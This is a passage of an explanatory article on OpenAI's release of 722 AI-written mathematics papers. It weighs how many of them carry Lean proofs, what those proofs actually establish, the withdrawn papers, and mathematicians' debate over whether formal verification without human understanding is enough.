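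For the other 362 problems, outsiders cannot search the model's reasoning to check whether it opened and copied an earlier solution. Even for the ten, they have only a compressed account, not a full log like the one Google DeepMind's team searched for its Erdős problems.

OpenAI also consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group advised on how to release results, and OpenAI does not suggest that the group's members checked the proofs. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

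Unlike the unit distance proof in May, these papers came with no report from outside mathematicians, and the announcement mentions no outside referees. At first, readers had little evidence that a paper without Lean code was correct, apart from its argument and OpenAI's decision to publish it.

### Counting the Lean proofs

Published counts of the Lean proofs differ, partly because people counted different things. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report by The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure, and Kevin Buzzard gives two others on Xena.

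| Source and date | What it counts | Number | Share of the manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early October | Main results formalised in Lean | 300 | 42% of 719 |
| Buzzard, 12 November | Papers with some Lean code | About 325 | "Around 45%" of 722 |
| Buzzard, 12 November | Theorems with Lean code | 290 | 40% of 722, if each belongs to one paper |
| Buzzard, 12 November | Theorems whose Lean code states the paper's main result | About 252 | 35% of 722, on the same assumption |

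The total of 719 leaves out the three withdrawn papers. The difference between 42% and 45% can be explained by the fact that a paper can have some Lean code without a Lean proof of its main result, and OpenAI had promised to add more code. Buzzard's 290 theorems could also be consistent with his 45% of papers, because there are nearly twice as many papers as problems, so two papers may share a theorem.

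OpenAI's count of 300 main results is harder to reconcile with Buzzard's last figure. He found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it, which leaves about 252. OpenAI may have counted differently, or some of its 300 may be among Buzzard's 38. Until someone publishes a list, the safest estimate is that between 250 and 300 main results have a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results have "a complete Lean certificate", which is probably too high.

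Buzzard doesn't accuse OpenAI of misleading anyone about the 38. He says the company only supplied code with the papers and never claimed that all of it covered the main theorem. His impression is that some formalisations were unfinished when OpenAI decided to publish, and that it released whatever it had.

### Lech's conjecture and Corollary 5.4

Paper 194 shows how much can depend on this. In it, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how far a point on a shape is from being smooth. For a curve through the origin given by a polynomial equation, the multiplicity at the origin is the lowest degree of any term. The smooth curve y = x² has multiplicity 1 there, because of the term y. The curve y² = x³, which has a sharp point at the origin, has multiplicity 2.

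Sending each point (x, y) to x maps the curve y² = x³ onto the x-axis. Over the complex numbers, every x except 0 has exactly two points of the curve above it, so the curve lies evenly over the axis. Algebraists call such a map flat. At the origin, the axis has multiplicity 1 and the curve above it has multiplicity 2. Lech conjectured that under a flat map, a point never has a higher multiplicity than a point lying above it. The paper claims this in every dimension, with no restriction on the number system.

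The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not Lech's conjecture. Buzzard still considers that an impressive achievement. But someone who saw "Lech's conjecture" in the title and a Lean file beside it could easily and mistakenly conclude that a computer had checked a proof of the 66-year-old conjecture.

Running more software would not correct the mistake. OpenAI keeps this formal statement in a folder of challenge files for comparator, so passing comparator's check would confirm only Corollary 5.4. The challenge and the solution here also came from the same company.

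The Lean code is still useful to a referee. Once somebody has confirmed that the file proves the corollary, the referee can take the corollary as given and spend the time on the rest of the proof of the full conjecture.

### The tests that remained

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Little had changed a month later. Buzzard lists four questions to ask before relying on a Lean project, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. He wrote that people had not yet answered all four for many of OpenAI's papers. He had no reason to think that any paper would fail, and he noted that nothing prevents others from running the tests.

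Some of this work should be quick. Buzzard needed less than five minutes to check the statement and compile the proof of the counterexample to Grothendieck's question. At that rate, one person could check 290 theorems in about 24 hours. But that statement used only definitions from mathlib, which is unusual for a research theorem. For many of OpenAI's papers, the reader will probably have to check new definitions as well, and needs to be a specialist in the field who can read Lean.

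Compiling the projects requires less expertise but more caution. Buzzard sandboxed Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem before he tried to compile it, and anyone testing hundreds of OpenAI's projects would want to do the same.

The existing Lean proofs are still useful evidence. A Lean proof of a precise statement is stronger evidence than a confident argument in prose, and only deliberately constructed code triggered the faults that people found in Lean over the summer. The uncertainty is mostly about which theorem each file proves. Lean code therefore makes a paper's formal statement worth reading, but it is only weak evidence for the abstract until someone has checked that the two match.

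### One sign error and three withdrawn papers

The three withdrawals came less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper, and that two other papers used a construction that depended on it. A wrong sign can invalidate an argument when the proof needs two quantities to cancel. If the proof takes them to be x and −x but the second is really x, they add up to 2x instead of 0, and every step that relies on the cancellation fails.

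One of the three is *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*. An abelian eightfold is a kind of smooth eight-dimensional shape, and a Weil class is a topological feature that some of these shapes have. According to the Hodge conjecture, Weil classes are algebraic, meaning that they come from smaller shapes that lie inside the eightfold and are defined by polynomial equations.

None of the three had Lean code, and this paper's subject may explain why it had none. Mathlib still lacks some of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, and a formal proof about Weil classes would first need much of the same material. If that is typical, the papers without Lean code are concentrated in fields where the theory is hardest to formalise, which often also have the fewest people able to referee them.

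The paper is dated 18 September, 18 days before the release. In that time OpenAI either missed the error or did not act on it, then withdrew the paper within a day of releasing it. Whether new readers found the error or OpenAI found it through further checks of its own, the company had published the paper before it finished checking it.

If the two dependent papers had been written as formal proofs in Lean, the list of axioms each one used would have shown that it relied on an unproved step. With ordinary papers, someone has to trace these dependencies by hand, which gets harder when one model writes hundreds of papers in a few weeks and some build on others.

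OpenAI keeps a public history of changes to the papers. By 10 October it had repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level. Repairs and withdrawals together had affected 17 papers, or 2.4% of the 722.

That percentage reflects how much people had read in the first four days more than how many papers contain errors. On 12 November, Buzzard still gave the number of withdrawals as three. This would be encouraging if people had read the other papers closely, but with 722 papers, many probably had no careful reader yet.

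When Tim Gehrunger used a model to search other recent papers for counterexamples, it reported major errors in 1.5% to 6% of them, depending on when they appeared. As a rough estimate, the same rates would mean major errors in 6 to 24 of the about 400 OpenAI papers that have no Lean code, compared with the three that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI's model may make fewer mistakes than human authors, or its mistakes may be harder to spot. Running the same kind of search on these 400 papers would be an inexpensive way to start finding out.

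Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples. These are often the easiest to check, because a reader may be able to test the example directly without following the reasoning that led to it. The rest use a general argument to prove or disprove a claim about infinitely many cases, and an error in any essential step can invalidate the argument.

### Whether the results are new

A Lean proof doesn't show whether somebody solved the problem earlier. Google DeepMind's team needed several rounds of searching to determine this for nine Erdős problems. OpenAI had 372 results from many different fields to check against earlier work.

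The company admits that the papers are weak in this respect. It promises in its announcement that future releases will have better citations, exposition and presentation. First Proof's experts had found the same weakness in most of the solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The risk of repeating earlier work varies between results. Specialists have worked on Lech's conjecture for decades, and it is hard to believe that they all overlooked a complete solution. The risk is much higher for the hundred or so problems solved only in special cases, because a special case can be a lemma or a passing remark in an old paper about another subject. People eventually found the solutions to several Erdős problems in such places.

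Problems with an active community get this kind of attention first. For example, Adamczewski and Bloom's results page tracks the October solutions to their chosen Erdős conjectures. Most of the 372 problems have no such page.

### Two papers a month

Most mathematicians post new work on arXiv, a free server for papers that have not been peer reviewed. On 1 October, before OpenAI's release, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) later put the limit and the release in the same headline. arXiv's notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions in all subjects had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

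One submitter would need just over thirty years to post 722 papers under this rule. OpenAI instead posted the papers on GitHub, which has no moderator, and set its own procedures for revising and citing them. It says it is looking for a site run by the mathematical community that would meet the advisory group's guidelines.

The limit did not reduce total submissions. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, in Times Higher Education, reported that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, then a record. A cap on each person restrains someone who submits ten papers a month, but not a thousand people who each submit one more than they used to. It also does not test quality, so a careful author with three good papers has to wait while someone else posts two bad ones.

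Journals review mathematics slowly and could hardly have settled the matter by December. They also depend on authors to answer referees' questions, and OpenAI's papers name only "OpenAI" as their author. A referee who got stuck on paper 194 would have no named mathematician to write to, and whoever answered at the company might not understand the proof better than the referee did.

### Is a checked proof enough if nobody has read it?

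The release sharpened a disagreement about what mathematicians want from a proof. Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture could not be fully verified by its referees, published his view three days later. He wants mathematics to be consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. An engineer who uses a theorem needs it to be true but does not need to know why. On this view, a sound Lean proof of the right statement is enough, even if no person ever reads it.

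Between 250 and 300 of the main results in the 722 papers could meet Hales's standard once people have checked the statements and compiled the code. The other 400 or so papers cannot meet it yet, however good they are. Under this standard, a reader could rely on Corollary 5.4 of paper 194 but would have to treat the full conjecture as unproved. Hales's position supports Lean proofs in general, but it also implies that OpenAI published more than half of its papers too early.

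Hales expects the gaps to shrink. He mentions a project that Jared Lichtman launched in September to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Lichtman invites people to imagine the next trillion lines, 400,000 times the size of mathlib. Even a small fraction of that could supply the definitions missing for papers like the one on Weil classes.

Stepan Nesterov, writing a week before the release, compares proofs with computer programs. People use neural networks that play chess because they work, even though nobody can explain which chess insights they use to beat a grandmaster. A Lean proof of a correct statement is similar, because anyone can run the check without following the argument. But the comparison does not support trusting a paper that has no Lean code and that nobody has yet read and understood. In October, a large part of OpenAI's release consisted of such papers.

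In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, says that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. It troubles him that people called the problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could examine the solutions.

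Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle at most twice. You can prove this by substituting the line's equation into the circle's, which gives a quadratic equation with at most two solutions, and Lean could check every step. You can also convince yourself by trying to picture a line that crosses three times. You will fail, but you learn something about circles by trying. Friedman thinks mathematicians build their intuition through years of this sort of doubt. He recalls describing a problem to a famous mathematician, who identified in one conversation the necessary hypotheses that he and his adviser had needed months to find.

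His charge of relying on authority is strongest when nobody has run the tests. A person who believes Lech's conjecture because the paper came with Lean code is trusting OpenAI, and has also misunderstood what OpenAI provided. The charge is weaker against someone who has read the formal statement, compiled the proof and run it through independent checkers. That person still trusts software, but anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test, which they can't do with an expert's private opinion.

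Friedman's standard also excludes nearly all of mathematics, because mathematicians routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. Nobody could apply it to all 722 papers, and it makes more sense as advice for someone about to build a career or a theory on a result.

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, had raised a different objection on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that the real goal is understanding, and that solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

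The proxy worked well while people did all the solving. A person who solved a problem that had been open for sixty years nearly always had to develop new ideas, and could then teach them to others. A single prompt and three hours of computing can produce the solution without any of that. The medallists warned against counting solved problems, as OpenAI and its observers do when they cite 372 results, or 90 from a list of 500.

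The case against them is that understanding can start with a solution. Within two weeks of OpenAI's theorem on parallel repetition, for instance, other researchers had built on it to prove a stronger one. A disproof can also save people from spending years trying to prove something false. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and longer programmes to help mathematicians understand the major results.

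Those efforts depend on experts who are already short of time. Signal Desk reports that more than three dozen mathematicians described the release to The Verge in words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", and according to the report's headline, making sense of it will take years. Funding can bring people together for a week, but the unit distance proof alone occupied nine mathematicians. The famous results will probably attract similar groups of readers. But if the few specialists in a minor problem are busy, its solution may be added to the count of solved problems without anybody learning anything from it.
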